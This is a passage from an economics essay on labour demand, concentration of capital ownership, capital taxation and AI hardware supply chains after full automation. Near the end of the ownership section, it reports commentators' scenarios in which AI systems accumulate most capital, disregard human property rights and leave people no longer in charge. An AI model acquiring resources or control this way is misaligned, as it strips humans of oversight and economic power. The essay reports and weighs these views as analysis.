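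Imas says that nobody has collected data on how much people would pay to keep a human in each job, and proposes to measure it by offering customers versions of a service in which a machine does everything, or everything except one task. Investors seem to agree with Imas for now. In *AI Premium*, Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu (2026) infer from share prices that AI is better news for occupations with a lot of interaction and communication than for analytical and scientific ones. But share prices reflect what investors expect from the next generation of AI products, which is far from full automation. Tastes may also change before then, partly because of AI.

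### Is there a fixed amount of status?

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in the 1970s that growth cannot satisfy everyone's wish for positional goods. Even a society rich enough to give every family a car cannot give every family a better car than the neighbours have. Imas sees this as a reason demand for exclusive human work will never run out. It could also mean that much of the extra spending leaves people no happier on average, since one person can move up in rank only if another moves down.

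The usual objection is that people belong to many communities, each with its own ranking. If a hundred chess players split from one league into ten, they have ten champions instead of one, but also ten people in last place, and the average player is still in the middle. Splitting helps only if people care most about the rankings in which they do well. A mediocre lawyer who is the best baker in the village may be content if both the lawyer and the neighbours care most about baking. More communities also need more coaches, organisers and judges, which would create some of the work Imas has in mind.

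The exclusion experiments suggest that new communities can create only a limited amount of the pleasure that Imas and Madarász measured, because it depends on outsiders wanting to get in. Excluding people who did not much want the shirt or the print added nothing to its value. Similarly, a title in a league that nobody else wants to join may bring the holder respect from its members, but little of that pleasure.

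People can also compete for status without employing anyone. Rich people already compete by owning sports teams, newspapers and rocket companies. Trammell thinks wealth will gradually pass to those who prefer to compete by investing, because they keep their money while others spend theirs on entourages. Two people competing to own the most machines could spend an enormous amount of income on them without hiring any musicians.

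### Checking what the machines have done

People may also stay in demand because someone has to check the machines' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of automation, but verification depends on the time of the limited number of people who know enough to judge. As the gap between the two costs grows, firms can produce far more than anyone can check, and Catalini and colleagues expect the profits to move to those who can certify the results or insure against their failure.

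They also think automation will shrink the supply of people who can check automated work. Junior lawyers and programmers learn judgement by doing routine work, so a firm that automates that work trains fewer future experts. Today's experts also have good reason to sell their knowledge as training data, which helps build their replacements.

But machines can already do much of the checking. A program can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a formal language, however long the proof is and whether a person or an AI wrote it. Someone must still confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one people care about, but that usually takes far less time than reading the proof. Programmers likewise run automatic tests and ask one AI system to review code from another. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI review can create false confidence, because similar systems tend to miss the same errors.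 The warning is reasonable, but it applies much less to a proof checker, which follows fixed rules and learns nothing from the system it checks.

By the paper's reasoning, firms can automate any task whose success they can measure, so they can also automate checking wherever a good test exists. Human checking then stays scarce in two situations. In the first, nobody can say in advance what a good result looks like, as with a new school curriculum or a city plan. Better tests would make such cases rarer over time. In the second, the law or the customer insists that a person or firm answer for mistakes. That could last much longer, but paying for mistakes takes money more than expertise, so insurers and large firms might receive much of the income instead of the experts.

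### Who would earn the money

The person who provides a scarce experience often does not own it. In simulations based on the shirt auctions, barring one person from a group of four raised the seller's expected revenue from $1.70 to $4.04, and all of the gain went to whoever controlled the sale. Imas accepts that tailors or teachers may still work for a company that keeps the profit, even when customers value their personal touch. On the image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied, artists had no say in the most important decision, the operator's choice to admit AI images.

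Performers with large audiences are in a stronger position, because one broadcast can reach millions of people who all want the same champion or singer. Trammell considers the possibility that only a few top entertainers keep labour's share of income up, while everyone else's pay keeps falling as a fraction of the economy. In that case, the scarcity of human work would benefit most workers very little.

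Care and teaching spread income more widely, since a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. Yet many people can learn this work, and workers who lose other jobs would compete for it. Imas gives the example of American telephone operators. Automatic exchanges replaced them between 1920 and 1940, and most found other work, but at lower pay and often with too few hours.

Local workers also need local customers with money. If income from the machines goes to a few owners, they could keep large staffs, but each would still have only 24 hours a day to enjoy other people's company. Imas expects the relational sector to do best in rich countries and worries more about poorer ones. Those countries grew by making commodities for export, and they may not have enough wealthy people at home to pay for human services instead.

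## Ownership of the machines after full automation

Tailors, nurses and musicians in an automated economy would need customers, and most of the customers' money would come from owning machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published at the end of 2025, Trammell and Patel argue that a small group would end up owning nearly all of the machines. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people and earn higher returns on their savings, so wealth concentrates from one generation to the next until a government redistributes it or a shock such as a war destroys it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but would probably be right about a fully automated future.

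### Why piling up capital used to raise wages

In the past, people who accumulated capital drove down the return on it. Trammell and Patel compare them to a small group who own all the oases in a desert. Water is so valuable that any one owner can profit by digging another well. But if they all dig until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water falls so far that their combined income shrinks even though they sell more, and everyone else gets cheap water. Workers gained from the accumulation of machinery in much the same way. Each had more equipment to use, so an hour of work produced more and employers paid more for it.

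This correction works only if machines need workers, and there is strong evidence that they have needed them so far. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Among countries with the latest technology, capital tends to receive a smaller share of income in those with more capital per worker. Inventors also work mainly on saving labour. If a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots could do the same jobs, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better, so inventors would concentrate on the robots instead.

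Piketty's evidence that capital's share of income rises and falls with the amount of capital came from Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when both countries had less capital relative to output and the capital share dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. They also cite Rognlie's finding that the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions once housing and depreciation are excluded.

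When machines need workers, adding more of them tends to lower their owners' income and raise wages. Robots that can work alone would end this correction, because their owners could keep adding more of them without lowering one another's income by much or raising anyone's wages.

### How labour's share shrinks as computing grows

Restrepo shows what this does to the division of income. In the simplest version of the model, where every kind of work is a bottleneck, output after full automation is

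Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's total computing power, H is the computing power machines would need to do everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Before full automation, computing and human skill multiply each other's effect. Afterwards their effects add, because a worker is worth the computing power the worker saves. Labour's share of income is therefore H/(Q + H).

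If H is 10 units, workers receive half of all income when the economy has 10 units of computing power and 1% when it has 990, even though each worker's pay is the same in both cases.

Restrepo's figures suggest how far labour's share of income could fall. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. A 2023 estimate put the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹, which equals between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, a tiny fraction of humanity's total. The long-run limit that Restrepo cites is 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Nobody knows how close an economy could get to this limit, but the work of eight billion people would earn a negligible share of income long before then.

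Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If a few workers moved to an imaginary zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they would earn as much as before. If wages outside had fallen below that level, the move would increase total output. But competitive markets already arrange production as efficiently as possible, so no such gain can exist, and wages outside must be at least as high. If workers in the zone also had to bid against data centres for land and electricity, they could end up worse off. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both, which is more convincing for electricity than for land in the middle of a city.

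The model also assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. Imas disputes this. If he is right, labour's share of income would settle at a higher level. Otherwise, nearly all income would go to the owners of machines.

### Who owns the machines at the start

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal ownership of the machines is. For income, it is the average gap between the incomes of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. It is 0 if everyone has the same income, and would be 0.9 if one person in ten had all the income and the other nine had none.

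Trammell and Patel give a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, but the bank report behind that figure is no longer online, and Trammell now suspects a mistake.) About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The bottom half of American households hold less than 3% of wealth and the top tenth hold 59%, according to a July 2026 speech on the website of the BIS, which serves central banks.

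Shares in companies are even more concentrated. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, and the next 9% own 39%. The bottom half own 1%, and 42% of Americans had no shares in 2022. Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.9, but they assume that everyone within each group owns the same amount, so the true figure is probably well above that.

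If all Americans held their wealth in the same share fund, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75 as the capital share approached 100%. But the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to do badly compared with shares. A cheap house contributes nothing to the production of chips, robots or energy. Very rich people might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but they would not want one of the million or so family homes around Kansas City. Most of a house's value comes from the building, which ages, or from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel think both would matter less and less.

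They are probably right about the building, since robots could put up a better one cheaply. Their claim about closeness is weaker. If people spent more on human company, as Imas expects, they would still have to live near one another to enjoy it. Housing's share of income has also risen for decades, as Rognlie showed, while manufactured goods became cheap. Houses could therefore hold their value, but their owners could still fall far behind people with shares in AI companies, whose profits would be growing with the economy.

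### How equal fortunes drift apart

Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income would settle around 0.95 after full automation if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and avoided financial disasters. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Persistent differences in saving or returns would push the coefficient above 0.95.

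A fortune grows each year by its return multiplied by the fraction of that return its owner reinvests. Unequal returns can therefore make fortunes unequal even when their owners reinvest the same fraction. If two families start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, one earning 8% a year and the other 6%, the first will own about 72% of their combined wealth after 50 years and about 87% after 100.

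Rich people have tended to save more than poor people. The cost of basic needs cannot fully explain this, because the pattern continues all the way up the income scale. In an automated economy, whoever kept saving more than others would eventually be among the richest, whatever their reasons for saving and whether or not they started out rich.

Today, heirs often interrupt the concentration of wealth by spending the family fortune, and their children can recover by working. When work brings in almost nothing compared with capital, a family could probably never recover from one extravagant generation. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the money quickly. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law generally makes them spend 5% of their assets a year, but that would barely slow their growth if returns were several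 times higher than they are today.

Rudolf Laine expects a milder result, in an essay that Scott Alexander discusses in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten). Laine predicts that inequality would freeze instead of growing, because everyone would have an equally good AI adviser. Everyone's money would then grow at the same rate, so each person's share of the total would stay about the same.

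Trammell and Patel agree that investing talent would stop mattering, but people given the same advice would still save different amounts. In an example from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the government pays everyone $50,000 a year and investments multiply a thousandfold in the first year. A person who saved half the payment would soon have $25 million, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next $50,000. People born later would be behind both the savers and the old rich, because they would have missed the years of fastest growth. Alexander says large families could break up some fortunes, but doubts that this would matter much, since other rich people would have few children.

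Equal advice also doesn't give everyone access to the same investments. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the American universities with the largest endowments earned the highest returns. He thought this was because they could afford better managers and had more investments to choose from. AI might remove the advantage of better managers, but the advantage of more choice depends partly on how many companies sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel report that the portion of American corporate capital in private firms has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

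They attribute this increase to the growing importance of intangible assets, such as unpublished technology. Outsiders find it hard to value such assets, and a firm that describes them publicly may help its competitors. Large investors can send experts to examine the firm in private, so they will pay more for a stake than small savers who have to guess. Many new firms also grow fastest while they are still private. This growth now creates some new fortunes for founders and early employees, which limits the advantage of old money. If AI systems did the founders' work, the gains would go to whoever financed the firms.

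Small savers have some indirect access, since public companies such as Microsoft can own stakes in private ones such as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. But Trammell and Patel expect firms to have less reason to go public as wealth becomes more concentrated, because everyone else's savings would be too small to be worth raising. AI could counter this by making it cheaper to pool small savings and value private companies. Trammell and Patel think these factors might narrow the gap in returns, but they doubt it would close.

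### Poor countries without capital

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Their many workers lacked good equipment and methods, so imported machines and know-how raised output quickly. Trammell and Patel, following a 2021 paper by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expect full automation to remove this advantage. A robot factory would produce as much in Switzerland as in Malawi, and a large workforce would no longer attract investors. A country that began with a tenth as much capital per person as another would continue to have roughly a tenth as much income per person.

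Natural resources would help some countries. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf because of the region's oil. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Even if poor countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would earn little from them compared with the income from machines. The 5% share could rise if robots and solar panels covered much of the Earth, but Trammell and Patel think that is a long way off.

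Foreign ownership also makes national inequality statistics less informative. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that income can look more equal within a country when foreigners own its machines. The largest incomes then go to people who live elsewhere, which leaves the country poorer. Gini coefficients calculated within each country would miss much of the concentration that Trammell and Patel predict.

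### Does unequal ownership matter if everyone is rich?

In the example of the two families, the one that fell behind still became 18 times richer in 50 years. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if they could meet everyone's material needs. Thompson accepts that people care about how they compare with others, citing Instagram, where people with comfortable lives watch strangers on private jets and feel poor. But he argues that if envy survived material abundance, the desire for human company would too, and people would still have paid work.

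This reply addresses worries about jobs better than worries about ownership. In Restrepo's model, people can keep their jobs and earn more than they do today, even though almost all income goes to the owners of computers.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would happily accept a thousandfold increase in wealth and a life without ageing even if other people owned galaxies. In *Dos Capital*, he writes that Patel disagrees and regards such inequality as a problem in itself. Mowshowitz takes more seriously the objection that enough wealth turns into power, since rich people can buy newspapers, influence elections and pay for favours from the government. This seems the better argument for limiting inequality, because it holds even if nobody feels envious.

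People without capital would also depend on others choosing to support them. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander jokes that because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, the worst readers need fear is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Zvi agrees that a tiny fraction of such an economy's wealth could keep everyone in comfort. But if the recipients could neither work nor threaten anyone, Zvi would call this support charity, even if it came through the tax system, and the donors could reduce it whenever they liked.

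The most basic objection is that people might not own the machines at all. Zvi says that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows mathematically from their premises, but finds several of the premises absurd. If AI systems made better investment decisions than people and could own property, they would gradually acquire most of the capital. If they could not own it, they might not respect human property rights either. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Jan Kulveit, who studies how humans could gradually lose influence to AI, similarly expects humanity's share to fall towards zero because AI systems would know much more than people about new kinds of capital.

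Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which the human share shrinks without any theft, because AI systems respect human property but accumulate their own machines faster. Inequality among people may even fall, since they all share a relatively stagnant part of the economy. Trammell and Patel explore only what Piketty's account of inequality would imply for an automated economy, and they give little attention to whether people would stay in charge of it. Their forecast applies only if people do, and Zvi and Kulveit have good reasons to doubt that they would.

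Voters might also step in long before full automation. Better Than Random's *Let them eat Nvidia chips* objects that Trammell and Patel skip the transition, and argues that people would revolt or vote for redistribution as their position worsened, unless the change happened overnight. The pace is uncertain, and in Restrepo's model it depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, the transition is gradual, because each job goes to machines only when there are enough computers to spare for it. If the limit is knowing how to automate a job, wages can drop suddenly when someone works out how. Sudden losses would probably provoke a political response. In a gradual transition, total wages rise throughout, so voters might feel no urgency while their share of income shrank.

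### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes. The rate has to rise with wealth. If a government took 2% of each fortune every year and spent it on, say, roads, the family earning 8% would still pull ahead of the family earning 6% just as quickly. To keep them level, the government would have to take an extra 1.9% or so of the faster-growing fortune each year.

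Such a tax would be easier to justify than it is today. A government would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work, and voters tend to regard inherited income as less deserved than wages. But the tax would slow growth, because when growth comes from building more machines, anything that discourages saving reduces the growth rate itself. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and people reinvest 60% of that, so the economy grows by 6% a year. If the tax reduced the reinvested share to 50%, growth would drop to 5%, and after 50 years the economy would be 38% smaller than without the tax.

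The owners could also move their capital, which is why the tax would have to be global. They wouldn't have to ship any machines, only build all their new ones elsewhere. Suppose an investor has $100 in each of two countries, and one raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all the earnings into the other country, the capital there reaches $200 in about eight years. If capital earns 100%, it reaches $300 in one year. Moving capital is easier still when machines wear out or become obsolete quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value a year, compared with the 5–10% that economists used to assume for capital in general.

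Governments have forced tax havens to cooperate before. In 2010, the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments from America to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland needed American business more than America needed Swiss banks. But a fully automated tax haven would not be limited by a small population, so it could attract enough capital for its economy to outgrow those of the countries trying to punish it. Zvi is less worried about havens, since major powers can restrict capital movements and impose their will on weaker countries. Zvi thinks the harder question is whether voters would still control the major powers.

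Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily. People seem to care less about money they leave behind than about money they will spend themselves, and about half of what they leave is left over because they died earlier than planned. An inheritance tax should therefore do less to discourage saving than a tax on the living. As Zvi points out, it would raise little if medicine ended ageing. A tax on land or minerals would not drive anything abroad, but it could not raise more than those resources earn, currently around 5% of income.

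The economist Tom Holden objected that people live on what they consume, so a government should tax spending and leave capital alone. A flat tax on spending does not discourage saving. Suppose it takes a fifth of whatever people spend. Then $100 buys $80 worth of goods today, or $88 worth after a year of saving at 10%, so waiting still brings 10% more. A 50% tax on investment income would cut that gain to 5%. In a January 2026 addition, Trammell and Patel accepted that a flat spending tax, with the proceeds shared equally, would avoid the usual inefficiencies, but they think capital would still end up in very few hands, only more slowly. A spending tax can therefore support everyone's standard of living, but a society that also wants to spread control of the machines has to tax large fortunes at higher rates.

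Other recent work suggests using different taxes at different stages. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* finds that a consumption tax could become a government's main source of revenue once AI displaces labour. Their short version, *The future of tax policy* (2026), advises governments to distinguish final services from productive investment. On that principle, a government might tax a family's AI tutor but not the AI a factory uses to design better machines.

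A consumption tax would fail later if autonomous AI systems used most of the economy's output for their own purposes, because humans would then consume only a small share of it. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing such systems as a harvesting problem. As with a forest, taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value the future compared with the present.

Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals in a single model. They expect physical machines, including chips and robots, to become the bottleneck after full automation, and their owners to receive nearly all income. AI software would be so plentiful that it earned almost nothing. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, might therefore reduce inequality at first but would have almost no effect later. Taxes on consumption, land and energy would help somewhat. A tax on machines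 would help most, together with schemes that share out the proceeds or the machines themselves. Any cash payments from the proceeds would have to rise with income from capital, or they would soon become trivial. Governments could also sell permits to build robots or chips. These would be harder to evade than a tax on existing machines.

Their model supports taxing capital, but it does not test Trammell and Patel's forecast, because it assumes that the concentration of capital ownership would stay constant without new policies. It therefore leaves out the effects of unequal saving and returns. It also does not predict how much a tax would slow growth. If wealth becomes more unequal, as Trammell and Patel expect, a tax that was adequate at first would have to increase over time.

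Sharing out ownership would not solve this permanently if people could sell their shares. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026) emphasizes that those who design the system can choose whether to allow such trades. A capital tax avoids the problem of resale but leaves the machines with their existing owners. With a rate close to 100% and the revenue divided equally, incomes would be equal, but a small group would still decide what the machines produced. Growiec and colleagues expect that group to hide its income, move capital abroad and lobby for smaller payments to everyone else.

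## Control of chips, data centres and electricity

If physical machines become the bottleneck after full automation, as Growiec and colleagues expect, the AI supply chain of 2025 and 2026 gives an early idea of who might own them. AI models run on chips, which are made in factories that need highly specialised machines. The chips also need memory, a building, electricity and, in most cases, a cloud company that rents out computers by the hour. One of these stages has a single supplier, while some others have dozens.

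### From chipmaking machines to chips

The most advanced chips have circuits so fine that factories print them with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that do this, which took it decades to develop. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the world's most advanced chips, including those of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Adding capacity takes years, even for a firm that has the machines and the know-how. TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. A newcomer would also have to learn the manufacturing process.

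Chip design is easier to enter, because a designer can pay TSMC to make the chips. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres this way. But Nvidia's customers have spent years writing software for its programming system, CUDA, and would have to adapt much of it for another company's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep training their models on Western chips for some years whenever they can get them.

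Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, shows how long a determined rival may need to catch up with Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. One reason for the gap is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories make more. Over the same period, however, it expects the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte to grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times.

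If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as China made for it, Huawei would have about as much as Nvidia. It would still produce only about 11% as much computing power, because the quality of its chips would then be the bottleneck. Huawei plans to improve them by stacking circuits vertically, but the first AI chip of this kind is not due until 2030.

### Memory and the price of a phone

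Ordinary buyers have noticed the memory shortage more than any other. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and AI servers. *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) cites findings from the market research firm IDC that multiyear supply agreements and committed AI orders now take up about half of all capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory that stores files.

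In August 2026, IDC analysts Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) expected the average phone to cost 27.6% more than a year earlier (*Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). By December IDC had softened its forecast for 2026 shipments from a 16.7% fall to a 14% fall, but it expected a further fall of 12.6% in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). The average price would rise by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. People would therefore spend about 2% more on phones in 2027 than in 2026 and get an eighth fewer. Much of the extra money presumably goes to the memory makers as scarcity rent.

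Long contracts also affect who gets the memory. A company that has ordered its memory for 2027 in advance can be fairly sure of getting it, while a small phone maker that buys month by month has to compete for what remains. Memory makers have good reason to like these contracts, because a new factory costs billions of dollars and they want to know that somebody will buy what it makes. But only a large customer can promise to buy that much for several years, so a shortage strengthens the companies that were already large, even without mergers.

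### What a four-year-old chip earns

The rent for Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, rose by nearly 60% in the year to November 2026, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (*英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成*, 2026). The estimate that Trammell and Patel cite implies that the chip should instead be losing value quickly.

Better models may have raised rents by making each hour of computing worth more, as Patel argues, but a shortage of newer chips may also be a cause. A comparison of rents supports this second explanation. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives rents for 7 September of $3.28 an hour for an H100 and $6.75 for the newer B200. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the computing an H100 does in an hour would cost $2.70 on a B200. Customers were therefore paying about a fifth more for the same computing on the older chip, which they would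 be unlikely to do if they could rent as many new chips as they wanted.

The price data are patchy, though. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price, based on only 36 listings, was $3.53. The rise may also have a financial cause. Nvidia's shares had lost nearly half their value since their October peak, and 星島日報 mentions an analysis that attributes the higher rents to tighter credit. A firm that cannot borrow to buy chips has to rent them, which would push up rents even if demand for computing had not grown.

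The stock of computers is not fixed. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022. Older chips kept their value during this growth because demand grew at least as fast, so the rent, which can vanish in Song's model, showed no sign of doing so.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Chips are of little use without a building that can power and cool them. The world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by the rocket company SpaceX. One of China's largest is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

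They worked this out largely from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. They inferred which buildings were running from blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapour. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would fill the racks. They concluded that Horinger has about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

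The estimate is rough, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, so it would still be about eight times as large at the top of that range. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips. Each has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so together they equal roughly 690,000 H100s, which is less than one American site had in November.

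Construction at Horinger has been fairly quick. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that buildings there take about two years on average from the start of work on the shell to full operation, and that the whole site has cost $6.4 billion so far. It projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. If Horinger instead grew as fast as the world total, it would reach Colossus 2's present size in just over two years.

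Horinger seems to be short of good chips rather than electricity. China has plenty of electricity, and Epoch AI's calculations assume that about a quarter of the rack space is empty. American companies can get far more computing power from Nvidia, so they more often struggle to get electricity and permission to build. Developers usually have to ask one local utility to connect a new data centre and then wait their turn. Some avoid the wait by generating their own power, as the AI company xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, but this brings the pollution closer to the neighbours.

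### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They supported restrictions or bans in all but one of them, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Defiance and three other communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. That limit would rule out even the first building at Horinger, which is estimated to use 42 megawatts. Piqua and four other Ohio communities banned data centres altogether.

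Voters were angry about electricity bills and pollution, according to Mahoney (2026), *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. They also objected to the cost to the public. In Texas, a sales tax exemption for data centres is on course to cost the state about $3.3 billion, according to research cited in Ruddock (2026), *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Gina Hinojosa, whom Texans elected governor the same day, had called for a halt to new projects until the legislature could restrict them.

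Forty local votes will not stop the industry, because it can build in the next county. They would matter more if states followed. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. Ohio already has more than 200 operating data centres, and a ban would protect their owners from new competition, as a ban on new housing protects homeowners. Voters may want to restrain the technology companies, but a ban could make the data centres that some of those companies already own scarcer and more valuable.

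Satellite images show that villages at Horinger were cleared to make way for the campus. Whether local people can refuse a data centre depends on law and politics, and it can affect the supply of computing as much as the price of a transformer does.

### Cloud customers who stay put

Most businesses rent computing from a cloud company rather than buy AI chips. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that Microsoft and Amazon each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024. Google came third with 5–10%. Microsoft and Amazon had also earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years, and the CMA expected their lead to last.

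One reason is that data centres and networks are largely a sunk cost, so a company cannot get the money back if it leaves the market. Suppose a server has to bring in £100 a month, of which £60 repays the cost of building it and £40 covers running it. If a newcomer appears, the established company can cut its price to £50 and still do better than by switching the server off. The newcomer has not built anything yet and needs the full £100, so it will stay away if it expects a price war. The established company may therefore never have to cut its price.

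Fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider in a year. Cloud companies charge egress fees for moving data out, which fall most heavily on customers with a lot of stored data. Each company's services also work differently, so a customer that moves must retrain staff and rewrite software. If moving costs £60,000 and a rival is £2,000 a month cheaper, the move takes two and a half years to pay for itself. The low switching rate alone doesn't prove that customers are trapped, since satisfied customers also stay, but many told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that the costs of moving or of using several clouds outweighed the benefits.

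The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider using its strongest powers over Amazon and Microsoft. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose a milder course, which Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* describes as a departure from that recommendation. Both companies agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch and to lower them for those who use several clouds, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the work involved in switching, which would weaken one of the barriers that protect the companies selling AI.

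### SpaceX and vertical integration

A company is vertically integrated when it owns several stages of a supply chain. SpaceX became a clear example in 2026. In February it absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). It also bought Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, and had renamed it Grok Build by early December (DevOps.com, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build*, 2026). SpaceX therefore owns the largest data centre, a family of models that can run in it and a product that brings those models to customers.

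The combination has ordinary commercial advantages. The maker of an independent coding tool has to pay a model developer, which pays a cloud company, and each adds its own profit. An integrated company can supply itself at cost. It also has a guaranteed use for its chips when outside demand falls, and it can learn where its models need to improve from how programmers use the tool. Before the purchase, Cursor was a customer for model developers, but it was also a potential competitor to xAI because it had started to train its own models, including Composer 2.5, which Patel described in a sponsor's message.

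Integration can also harm rivals who depend on one of the stages. The CMA found that this happens with Microsoft software that many businesses need and can run on Microsoft's cloud or someone else's. For some products, Amazon and Google can pay Microsoft more for the software than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers do, which puts them at a disadvantage. SpaceX could similarly offer its best models only through its own tool, or keep Colossus 2 for itself when computing is short, though it has not been shown to do either.

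Owning the largest data centre does not guarantee the best model. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in November that Grok 4.8 was not as good as a model from Anthropic. Model development is one of the more competitive stages of the AI supply chain. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the cheapest suitable model that anyone can download completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Customers can switch between developers, but nearly all developers need the same few suppliers of chips and memory.

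### Which shortages would last

Investment will probably end the memory shortage. High prices have encouraged memory makers to expand, and the research firm TrendForce expects contract prices for all types of DRAM to start falling in early 2028, as the Japanese site すまほん!! reports in *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). The forecast assumes that server sales will grow more slowly by then. IDC expects no relief for phone and computer buyers until late 2028. If either forecast is right, today's memory makers cannot count on the shortage to give them lasting power.

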